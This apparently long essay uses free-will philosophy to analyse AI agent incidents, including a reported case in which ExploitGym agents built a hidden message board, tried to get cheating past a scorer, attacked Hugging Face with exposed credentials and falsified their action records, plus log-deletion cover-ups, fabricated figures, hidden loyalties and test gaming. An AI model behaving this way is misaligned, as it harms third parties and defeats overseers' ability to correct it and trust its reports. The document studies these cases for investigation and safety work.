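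Most of the Moltbook agents run on software called OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setting up the software creates a job called "Proactive check", which by default wakes the agent every 30 minutes without a message from anyone. The owner can change or delete the job. During a run, the agent can update the notes attached to the job to leave itself something to do next time.

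Such an agent appears to prompt itself, but a timer starts it. Psychologists sometimes call an action self-initiated if its cue was internal, and *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay* gives elapsed time as an example of such a cue. A scheduled run would then be self-initiated if the timer counts as part of the agent, but not if the agent is only the model. The answer matters little, as the case of abdominal pain shows, and what the agent does once it is running matters more.

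For *A Life of Its Own* (2026), Feng, Xiao and Shen inspected the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. In the code, a timer or a long silence typically triggers the model, and the model's output determines what the companion does. One participant had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. By her account, her companion later looked up the school's website after a scheduled wake-up, without being asked. She knew that "waking him up was programmed", but thought he had decided for himself what to do.

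She was right to separate the two. The timer explains why the agent acted at that moment, but not why it looked up that school. By Haggard's standard, the search was more like a voluntary action than an answer to a direct question would have been, because it drew on an old conversation and no current message called for it. The search is weaker evidence that the companion wanted anything for itself, since the stored conversation and a set-up designed around the relationship could explain the choice just as well.

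The code can also make an agent seem more eager to act than it is. One add-on that Feng and colleagues inspected sends the user's phone whatever the model writes, unless the model outputs a specific marker for taking no action. An unexpected message from that add-on is therefore poor evidence that the agent wanted to contact the user.

An agent can also have the opportunity to pursue an aim without having one. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks with scheduled wake-ups. The agents could have written themselves lists of steps and worked through them for days, but they rarely or never did so unless people told them to. They tended to ask for detailed instructions instead, in one case even after being told to act autonomously. The scheduling software was unreliable, but the researchers didn't see more initiative after they fixed it.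 Developers have since released more capable models, which may behave differently.

### Which motives are one's own

People have some motives they would rather be without, and philosophers have tried to explain which of a person's motives are really theirs. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compared three drug addicts who all want the drug. The unwilling addict wants not to act on this desire, so when he takes the drug he feels that something other than his own will is making him. The willing addict is glad to have the desire. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one it is. In Frankfurt's view, a person makes a motive their own by having a higher-order desire to act on it.

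A very capable agent could be a wanton, because a wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants. The agent in the cover-up version plans carefully to hide its record, but nothing in the story implies that it has any view about being moved by that goal. Asking the agent wouldn't settle whether it does, because its training also shapes how it talks about itself.

An agent that can influence its own future motives, for example by editing its standing instructions, might keep a goal without endorsing it in Frankfurt's sense. If it wants to hide its record, it has a reason to go on wanting this, since otherwise the record might come out. It would be more revealing if the agent tried to remove a goal that still motivated it, as an unwilling addict might.

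Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a higher-order desire is just another desire. If a desire needs a higher one to make it the person's own, the higher one seems to need a still higher one, which leads to a regress much like Ryle's. Watson instead distinguished what people value from what moves them. A squash player who is losing badly might want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet without thinking it would be good to do so. In Watson's account, people act freely when what moves them agrees with what they value.

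This theory applies quite naturally to a model in which one circuit drives a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. If that judgement is the model's evaluation, the behaviour resembles the squash player's urge. But the evaluation is hard to identify, because a model's moral judgements can contradict one another and picking one of them as what it values would be arbitrary. A better candidate would be a judgement that stays the same when the prompt changes and affects at least some of what the model does.

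John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), added a condition about history. A person controls an action, in their sense, if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. The mechanism must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and it must respond to a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation. It becomes the person's own through a process of coming to see themselves, based on evidence, as the source of what they do and as a fair target for praise and blame.

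An investigator can test for responsiveness to reasons by replaying the audit-log job, telling some copies of the agent that the deletion would break the law and others that it would slightly inconvenience one employee. If the agent stopped for the minor reason but not for the serious one, its responses would not form an intelligible pattern.

The condition about history is harder to apply. Models learn from text in which people hold one another responsible, and the models often apologise, as the coding agent that wiped a user's drive did. An investigator could test whether such apologies rest on evidence by accusing an agent of a deletion that the log clearly shows never happened. If the agent apologised just as readily, it would be producing the words that usually follow an accusation, and would not meet the condition.

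### The manipulation argument

Derk Pereboom uses four cases to argue against theories like these. In each case, a man called Plum kills someone for selfish reasons, endorses his desires and can respond to reasons. The cases differ only in the origin of his selfishness. The last column of the table applies the same sequence to an agent that deletes logs to hide its conduct.

| Case | Plum | The audit-log agent |
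|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists manipulate his brain as he reasons | An engineer alters the model's internal activity during the run |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | An engineer fine-tuned the model to have this goal |
| 3 | His community trained him rigorously as a child | The developer rewarded concealment throughout training |
| 4 | He grew up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything | The scoring rewarded concealment by accident |

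Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible even in the last case, where Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the state of her deterministic universe, so she can assemble a zygote that will grow into Ernie, a man who will bring the event about after careful, rational deliberation. Only Ernie's origin is unusual. If he doesn't act freely, it is hard to explain why anyone else in that universe would, since their zygotes also had causes that fixed what they would do. Mele presents this argument without endorsing it.

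Applied to language models, the argument looks like this:

1. Whoever acts from values that others installed is not the source of the act.
2. Training installs all of a model's values.
3. So nothing a model does is its own.

The word "installed" is ambiguous. If it means that someone put the values there on purpose, the second premise is false. Training a model on bad advice about cars can lead it to recommend robbing banks, even if nobody at the developer wanted that. If "installed" covers any process that the agent didn't control, the second premise is plausible, but the first then applies to far more than models. Pereboom would accept the wider meaning. He argues that replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that nobody designed would make no difference to Plum's responsibility.

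### Upbringing, structure and bypassing

On the wider meaning, the argument disqualifies people too, because nobody chooses their genes or their early upbringing. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that a judge doesn't require defendants to have controlled everything that formed their character, since that would rule out legal responsibility. This doesn't refute Pereboom, who accepts that people lack the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame, but it does mean the argument can't show that people have something models lack.

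Someone who wants to show that a trained goal can't be the system's own has to find a relevant difference between training and upbringing. A developer has more control than a parent, because it chooses the tasks and how they are scored, and can test the result and start again. But models still develop habits that their developers neither wanted nor expected. A more promising difference is that children take part in their upbringing. They argue, resist, and later abandon some of what they learned. Models have no comparable say in how training changes their weights, though a very young child doesn't have much say either.

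Another reply is that only the present structure of an agent's motives matters. Frankfurt later held that if people identify with their desires, how they acquired those desires is irrelevant. Two models with identical weights would then own their goals equally, even if one acquired them through sabotage and the other by accident. This view would help an investigator who had the weights but no record of the training.

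Mele has a case that makes this reply hard to accept. Ann is a philosopher devoted to her work. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, until her dean has her brainwashed overnight and she wakes up with Ann's values. Ann and Beth now have the same structure of motives, but Beth's devotion to philosophy doesn't seem her own. Mele's explanation is that the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to assess and change her values. On this view, history matters because a person's values can be changed in a way that bypasses a capacity she already had.

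This condition fits the training of a model badly. The weights start out as random numbers, so at that stage there is no agent with values whose judgement the training could bypass. Training from scratch meets the condition only for that reason, and so does Ernie. Meeting it this way is not evidence that the model's values are its own in any positive sense.

Later fine-tuning is more like what happened to Beth. By then the model has fairly settled dispositions and can discuss values at length, but the developer can change its weights without persuading it of anything. If the model could assess its values in Mele's sense, training it on bad advice bypassed that capacity. Any retraining that repaired the damage bypassed it too, so the repaired model's good conduct would be no more its own than its bad conduct was.

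A model's existing dispositions have some influence on what training teaches it. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, rewarding the same cheating led to much less misalignment when the prompt described the cheating as acceptable. This isn't the same as assessing a value and accepting it. An agent that rewrites its own instruction file, as the one behind the matplotlib post could, comes closer, because it can read the old text and reason about it. But it judges the text by standards it got from training.

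### List's three conditions

List defines free will by what an agent can do, whatever the origin of its values. An AI system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, so it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities, so there are different courses of action it could take.
- It has causal control, so its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

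A system probably meets these conditions if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. A simple chess computer doesn't meet them, because a rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play equally well. Free will in this sense requires neither consciousness nor unpredictability. List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, because he always does, but he still chooses it.

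The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that AI systems don't act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. In reply, List argues that a system can make choices while it is active even if it needs a prompt to become active. He compares the inactive system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for a time.

Causal control requires that the agent wouldn't have performed the action without the intention, and that it would perform it again with the same intention in similar circumstances. If the scaffolding runs a command to delete logs that the agent was only considering, the deletion doesn't meet the first requirement, because it would have happened without any intention to delete. An agent that has the same aim in ten replays but deletes the logs in only one may not meet the second, because its aim alone doesn't explain the deletion.

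Alternative possibilities are more controversial, because the software that runs a model can be deterministic. List addresses this by distinguishing levels of description. The same beliefs and goals are compatible with many detailed states of the machine, and these can lead to different actions. More than one action is therefore possible given the agent's beliefs and goals, even if only one is possible given the state of every circuit.

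Ville Kokko objects that List hasn't dealt with the old problem that leaving an action undetermined may reduce an agent's control over it. Suppose a model has reasoned that it must keep the logs, but gives the delete command a probability of one in a thousand, and the random draw selects it. Both actions were open to the model, but the deletion doesn't reflect its reasons. List could answer that such a deletion fails the condition of causal control. That seems right, but then the openness itself adds nothing to the agent's control.

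*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* accepts List's conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It argues that a goal coded by a developer doesn't originate with the system, however cleverly the system pursues it. In the paper's view, stronger free will would require the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values, and that ability requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt.

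Developers don't code most of a language model's goals, and may not want some of them, so the point about origins holds only in a weaker form. The fact that nobody chose a goal doesn't mean that the system chose it. The ability to revise goals is a useful addition to List's conditions, and researchers could look for it in behaviour. It is much less clear that this ability requires feelings. Keshet questions more generally whether successfully predicting a system by treating it as an agent establishes that it has commitments of its own. List treats that success only as evidence, so they disagree about how strong the evidence is.

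Even if List is right, his conditions don't distinguish the shortcut from the cover-up. In both, the agent could have left the logs alone, and its aims determined whether it did. A person who freely chooses to do what an employer asks is still pursuing the employer's goal.

### A goal that persists

The definition that goes with the audit-log story is easier to apply in an incident report. A goal is the system's own if it guides the system across tasks and prompts and doesn't come from the current instruction. It doesn't matter how the system acquired the goal, whether it endorses the goal, or whether it is conscious.

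Investigators would test the cover-up agent by giving copies of it many unrelated jobs, with differently worded prompts that don't mention the agent's record, and counting how often the copies remove evidence of their conduct. If they do so in most jobs, the agent will probably have the same goal in its next job, and a company needs to know that when deciding whether to keep using it.

The definition works only if "goal" excludes habits, such as writing careless wildcards, because habits can also persist across tasks. Replaying a task with changes to what the behaviour would achieve can help rule out a habit.

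Some aims recur because they are useful for almost any task. For example, an agent might look for passwords with broader access whenever it gets stuck. If it stops looking once it can finish the task without them, the aim came from the instruction it was following each time. An agent that kept collecting them even then would be a better candidate for having a goal of its own.

"The current instruction" should also be read broadly, to include anything a principal has told the agent that is still in effect. An order that an administrator gave last month may survive in a memory file and guide the agent through dozens of later jobs. The goal would still be the administrator's, even if it appears nowhere in today's prompt. Clearing the memory files before a replay would show whether a goal depends on them. If it does, the next step is to find out who wrote the entry, which could be a principal,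 an attacker or the agent itself.

A goal can be more or less persistent. It might appear only in coding tasks, only when the model takes on a certain persona, or in only one run out of ten. Investigators should report the range of tasks and prompts they tried and how often the goal appeared, because "it has its own goal" suggests that the goal is always there.

A model's own goal in this sense can be a good one, such as protecting users from harm whatever its instructions. The test sometimes gives a different answer from the philosophical theories. An agent that endorsed the administrator's request and carried it out would be acting on its own motive by Frankfurt's standard, but it wouldn't have a goal of its own by this test. An agent that kept hiding its record while trying to rid itself of the urge would have a goal of its own, although Frankfurt would compare it to the unwilling addict.

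The definition is furthest from ordinary usage when somebody has planted the goal. Suppose a rival company secretly adds examples to the training data so that the agent will destroy audit logs wherever it works. The goal would persist across tasks and prompts, and no principal would have asked for it, so under the definition it would count as the agent's own, though most people would say it was the rival's. An incident report can avoid this confusion by calling the goal "persistent" and saying separately who, if anyone, put it there.

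## Which thing acted: model, instance, character or group

In the cover-up version of the audit-log story, the agent deletes the logs because they show that it broke rules on earlier jobs. But a separate instance, with its own context, did each of those jobs, and the instance that deleted the logs may not have broken any rules before that. The agent was hiding its own misconduct only if "the agent" means something that lasts longer than one run.

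### Five candidates

"The agent" could mean the weights, one instance, the character the model plays, the whole system (model, prompts, tools and stored files), or a group of instances working together.

| Candidate | What would count as its goal | Its memory | How long it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An aim that many instances show, whatever their prompts | What training left in the weights | Until someone retrains them or deletes every copy |
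| Instance | The aim that guides one run | Its context | Until the run ends |
| Character | The aim that makes sense of the part | What the context and training supply about the part | As long as some model plays it |
| Whole system | The aim that model, prompts and files pursue together | Stored files as well as the context | As long as its owner keeps the set-up going, even with a new model |
| Group | An aim that the members' work serves and that outlasts any one member | Shared messages and files | As long as its organisation survives changes of membership |

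If a system's own goal is defined as one that guides it across tasks and prompts, the definition fits the weights and the whole system best. An instance often gets only one task, so nobody can see whether its goal carries over to another. Investigators can run more copies, but these are new instances that share the original's weights.

In a new version of the story, the inherited note, whether the agent acted on its own can depend on which thing we mean by "the agent". On Monday, an instance writes "clear the audit folder whenever the disk is full" in the agent's memory file, though no principal asked for this. On Friday, another instance reads the note and obeys it. Friday's instance took the aim from its context. The whole system includes the note, so it has an aim that persists from job to job and that no principal gave it. Copies with an empty memory file leave the logs alone, so the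 weights have no such goal. The company should delete the note. It wouldn't need to retrain the model, and replacing the model while keeping the file might change nothing.

### The character's motive

A language model can write as a doctor, a pirate or a helpful assistant. If an agent writes that it must protect itself, the motive may belong to a character. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops this view using the game of twenty questions, in which one player picks an object and answers questions about it. A model in that role answers as if it had picked an object. But if someone reruns the final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it never settled on one.

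Shanahan and colleagues think that, at any point, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and that each new sentence rules some of them out. They think the model's behaviour can still be harmful. A model playing a character that is afraid of being shut down can send real threats if it has access to email.

A fictional character's motive may help explain what a model does. If the model works out its next command from what the character would want, that motive is part of what produces the command. When an actor playing Hamlet stabs Polonius through the curtain, Hamlet's suspicion doesn't explain why the actor's arm moves, because the actor has other reasons, such as performing the play. On the role-play view, a model may have no reasons apart from the character's. Replaying the cover-up with a spotless record would test whether the character's motive helped produce the command.

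Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) extends this view to training. According to the theory, a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who slips insecure code into an answer is probably malicious, so training on such code can produce a character who is malicious in other ways. The theory would also explain why Jose and Stastny's models behaved better when the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, since someone who cheats with permission isn't necessarily dishonest.

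The theory doesn't settle how much of the behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the network runs the character much as a computer runs a program, and has no aims apart from the character's. At the other, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant because that serves them, so the Assistant's stated motive would hide the real one. If a model deleted incriminating logs no matter which character its prompt gave it, the character would be a poor explanation. If it deleted them only when playing one character, the company might be able to stop it by changing the prompt or training that evokes that character.

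### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and transcripts.

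Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use one specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and were not supposed to have any contact. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had an impossible task. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

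On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 found that it could leave short messages in a software store that all the agents used. It had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

One agent worked out within an hour how to calculate the flag for any task without doing it, and another soon confirmed the method. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have just submitted their flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. A later agent with PHASEONE10841's task and a much larger computing budget took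 over PHASEONE10841's notes and organised much of this work, sending about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

The attack grew out of this search. On 10 July, an agent looking for material on Hugging Face found working credentials exposed online. The next day it found a way in, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. About 700 agents took part in all, including over 90% of the 533 that were already active on the board. The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained private data, and at least 96 falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

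Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that declined to take part, because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept attacking but held back from a step that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and first asked the board for consent. The agent that had found the credentials vetoed the email, objecting that it would be social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to gain access. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

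Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. California later sued OpenAI (see the section on liability).

No human chose the attack, and the task instructions allowed the use of only the specified flaw. The attack was therefore unsupervised, uninstructed and unauthorised, whether "it" refers to the model, the instance, the character or the group. An assignment from another agent doesn't change this, because that agent is not a principal.

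### Three accounts of the motive

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could assign several motives to one agent:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials.
- 44 were exploring in case they found something useful.
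- 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records. The investigators didn't check these classifications carefully, and the two categories overlap, since an agent might read another agent's record to learn how the scorer had handled it. But the general conclusion has other support, because the agents already knew how to calculate their flags and had aimed much of their earlier work at the scorer.

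OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluations. It says agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold relevant models, datasets and solutions, which suggests they were searching for answers. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that mostly had an answer and wanted to know how to get it accepted. In both accounts the attack was a means of passing the test, so neither requires the agents to have had a goal unrelated to their task. The accounts differ on whether the agents were trying to do the task or to fool whoever marked it, and a developer would need to know which in order to change the training.

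Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The disclosure attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" that drove it "end to end", and refers to a single attacker running a campaign. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions but none of the agents' reasoning. The company was right that software had carried out the attack. It also guessed, reasonably given the log but wrongly, that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one.

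Wijk and colleagues saw far more, though within limits that OpenAI set. They had six days at its offices over three visits. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done anything worse. Events after 13 July were also out of scope, although agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and a larger set on the third visit covered a little over 90%. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought.

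The investigators also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they weren't confident that they would have caught it lying. Their account is therefore stronger on who sent what than on why.

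### Whether there is a stable agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents lack the stable identity of ordinary agents. They set four conditions that anything must meet before it can count as an agent:

- **Identifiability:** an observer can tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
- **Continuity:** it remains the same agent during a run.
- **Persistence:** it remains the same agent from one run to another, and small disturbances don't transform it.
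- **Consistency:** its descriptions, aims and actions don't contradict one another.

They argue that the underlying model makes all four hard to meet. It keeps no record between calls, its output varies for the same prompt, small changes in wording can alter what it does, and it interacts with the world only through text. A body helps anchor a person's identity, and the law anchors a company's. An agent's stored context makes it look continuous, but whoever trims or rearranges that text can erase its earlier commitments.

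How serious this is depends on the candidate. The model keeps no record between calls, but the whole system does, in files that are as much a part of it as the model is. If two runs of one prompt end differently, that counts against the claim that the weights have a firm plan, but not against the claim that a particular instance deleted the logs on Tuesday. People also forget commitments and answer differently when a question is reworded, so some instability is compatible with being an agent. Perrier and Bennett themselves recommend measuring these properties in each system, which makes sense only if some systems do better than others.

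The agents on the message board did fairly well on identifiability and continuity. They chose names, and the investigators found that a name usually referred to one consistent agent. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and another six to a likely sender. Some agents pursued the same project for days.

Other evidence from the board supports Perrier and Bennett. Technical resets returned some agents to an earlier state, and one agent then found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. Another agent posted under someone else's name by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. On 13 July, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them published keys for checking the signatures. A signature proves only that the sender holds a certain key, so an agent that had lost its memory could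 still sign, and so could a different instance with a copy of the key. Signing let the agents keep track of who was speaking without having to settle what makes two instances the same agent.

### Instructions that outlast their author

One instance can influence another through text it leaves behind, as in the inherited note. PHASEONE10841 did this when it passed its findings to the agent with the larger budget. That agent called PHASEONE10841 its "predecessor", although the two were running at the same time. It skipped a check because the check was marked as done in the notes. It then sent out assignments, and the agents that took them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

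Lemieux and Abouzeid mention a more direct form, in which agents wrote instructions into their own future contexts. The agent behind the matplotlib post had permission to rewrite its own character file and may have done something similar.

Training is another route. OpenAI traces the first message board to May, when an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased the messages. Two days later, agents running on a model that had trained during that period built a new board by a different method.

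OpenAI had in effect cleared the agents' shared memory, and the behaviour still came back, which suggests that it had become a habit stored in the model's weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, one of the investigators says that training may have directly rewarded the use of such boards. But the agents again had impossible tasks and a shared store, so they might have reinvented the board without any such habit. PHASEONE10841 reached the idea only after hours of experimenting, and it didn't know that other agents had set up a smaller board earlier that day.

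A project can also pass from one model to another through text. Cotra infers from OpenAI's timeline that agents running on a different model found the July messages on the 19th, built on them and completed a step that the earlier agents had failed to complete. If so, no single instance or set of weights carried out the whole project, and the group is the best candidate for what continued.

### Was the group an agent?

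Lemieux and Abouzeid allow "one coordinated set of agents" to be the unit that departs from a rule. But coordination alone doesn't make a group an agent. Drivers who all keep to one side of the road are coordinated, but they don't form an agent together. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit require an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. A group can meet these conditions if it is organised so that its judgements and aims are reasonably coherent. Its members don't have to intend to form an agent.

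List and Pettit use voting to show why a group's organisation matters. Suppose three instances manage the company's server and should delete the logs only if more space is needed and a backup exists.

| Instance | Is more space needed? | Is there a backup? | Delete the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reason for deleting the logs has majority support, but most members oppose deleting them. The group needs a procedure to avoid contradicting itself. If it votes on the two factual questions and acts on the results, it deletes the logs, although two of its three members would have kept them. In one sense, then, the decision belongs to the group but not to most of its members.

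The group of agents on the message board had something like shared beliefs. Agents dropped a theory about the technical resets when others reported counterexamples, and hundreds of them acted on the same mistaken belief about the scorer. The group also had a lasting aim of getting cheating past the scorer, which new arrivals took up. It even had rules for acting, under which projects had owners and agents could call for a hold or veto a plan. In one case, the only agent with the right to update a shared file went silent. A teammate looked up how others had handled this before, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected.

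But the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Others ignored holds or overwrote each other's work. No procedure settled what the board as a whole believed or wanted, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack without any collective decision. The small teams, with their owners and vetoes, came closer to meeting List and Pettit's conditions than the board of 1,200 did.

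Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, thinks the agents were more like one person than a conspiracy, because they shared a base model, a context and a prompt. This helps explain why so many joined, since 700 copies making the same choice are not 700 independent judgements. But shared weights can make instances agree without making them a single agent, and Patel's description doesn't explain the division of labour, the vetoes or the quarrels. A second model also took part.

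A group can act on its own even if each member only follows its task and its peers. Every assignment on the board came from an agent, and an agent that carried one out was doing what another had asked. But no principal had asked for any of the projects, so tracing the requests back would never lead to a human who wanted Hugging Face attacked. The group's goal of passing the test, however, came from the tasks OpenAI had set, which makes the attack more like the shortcut than the cover-up.

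The sacrifices that some agents made are the hardest part to classify. To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed members to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. When a task failed, the group had lost it in pursuit of its own aim, but the volunteer had given up the goal in its instructions to help others, which no principal had asked it to do. The willingness to help could also be a habit trained into the model's weights, since OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings.

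The agents' willingness to volunteer had limits. Many volunteers had little budget left or thought that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they expected to lose little. One agent with a large budget hesitated, but others pressed it, and it agreed after reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero. The agent that had first proposed one of these experiments withdrew minutes before its turn because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

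## How investigators find out why a system acted

Investigators agree on which agents attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators have described the purpose of the attack differently. An investigator can usually tell from a log who acted. To find out why, the investigator has to work out what the agent would have done if something had been different, which logs don't record.

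In their study of 18 incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid allowed "high" confidence in a cause only with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. One row met this standard, and they rated seven others medium and eight low. In six of those eight, the evidence on who acted was rated high. One of these concerns an OpenAI model in training that had to find earnings data for a county. When ordinary retrieval failed, the model used a leaked access key, still got no data, and then reported nine figures that it claimed to have copied from a chart. The record of each step is good, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned that complete-looking answers earn rewards or had some other reason to invent the figures.

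Outsiders can sometimes work out whose agent took an action without the developer's logs. Transluce, an AI research organisation, used public records of web requests to find three cases where agents had probed public data providers for weaknesses after normal requests failed. It linked two of the cases to OpenAI's agents by their targets, tactics and timing.

*Deviant Machines* also treats the cause of those probes as less certain than the actions themselves. A general obstacle is that a model can respond differently to the same input. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. This variability matters less for attribution, which needs only a record of what happened once. A causal explanation depends on what would happen in other runs, so investigators have to estimate how often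 the behavior occurs.

### Reading the chain of thought

Investigators usually start with the model's chain of thought, because it can suggest explanations they would never have considered. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.5. Testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the model's search results, and the model made up different results. This looked like deception to protect the company, but closer inspection showed that the model had taken the planted material for the kind of attack it had been trained to ignore.

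A chain of thought can also leave out or understate the main cause. Aditya and Gerson, in the MATS research programme, asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product for surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. It gave many reasons, including the law and the interests of investors, and ethics wasn't the one it cited most often. But removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change.

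Training can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their reasoning. The models learned to hide the intentions and went on misbehaving. A developer that trains models this way may therefore lose evidence it will need after an incident.

### Running the events again

Investigators can restore the context as it stood at a chosen step and let the model continue many times, a method called resampling. This shows how likely the action was from that point, and comparing different starting points can show when it became likely. To test whether one piece of the context caused the action, investigators can edit that piece before resampling.

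*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of an event in a run:

ΔU(*e*) = U(*τ*) − U(*τ* with *e* removed)

Here *τ* is the run, *e* is the event, and U measures how well the agent achieved its goal. An investigator can apply the same subtraction to the rate of a harmful action. If an agent deletes the audit logs in 90% of replays, but in only 20% after the investigator removes a warning that the disk is full, the warning accounts for 70 percentage points of the deletion rate.

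The subtraction can miss a cause that has a substitute. Suppose the agent has read two disk warnings and either is enough to prompt the deletion. Removing one leaves the deletion rate at 90%, so neither seems to have an effect. Removing both cuts the rate to 10%. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages an event's effect over every order in which the events could be added. Whichever warning is added first raises the rate by 80 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of 40.

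Aditya and Gerson ran into this problem with the investment email. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after they had removed several other reasons for disclosure. No single change brought the disclosure rate close to zero, but a combination brought it down to about 3%.

An edit can also change more than the investigator intended, as the mention of C-4 did in the conversation with GPT-4, so edits need controls. If the investigator chose a scenario because it produced an unusually high rate of misbehaviour, they also need a fresh baseline, because the rate will tend to fall in the next batch of runs even if the edit does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Järviniemi and colleagues took steps to guard against it.

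To run a replay, investigators also need at least the full transcript and copies of the files as they stood at the time. If the agent dealt with live websites, those sites may have changed, and another model may have to simulate their responses. A replay that starts partway through includes everything the agent had already done, which may make the agent more likely to continue.

### Asking the model and looking inside it

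Investigators can interrupt a replay and ask the model what it is doing. The answers are sometimes revealing, but models can also conceal things. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models do not admit when asked. Even a model that is not concealing anything may give a fluent answer that omits the document or stored memory that influenced its behaviour, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out.

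A model's answer about what it would do in a hypothetical case is even weaker evidence. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' answers to written dilemmas with their behavior in coding tasks that included a faulty test. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 83 of 120 coding episodes by writing code to satisfy the faulty test. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut in two dilemmas and cheated in all 120 episodes.

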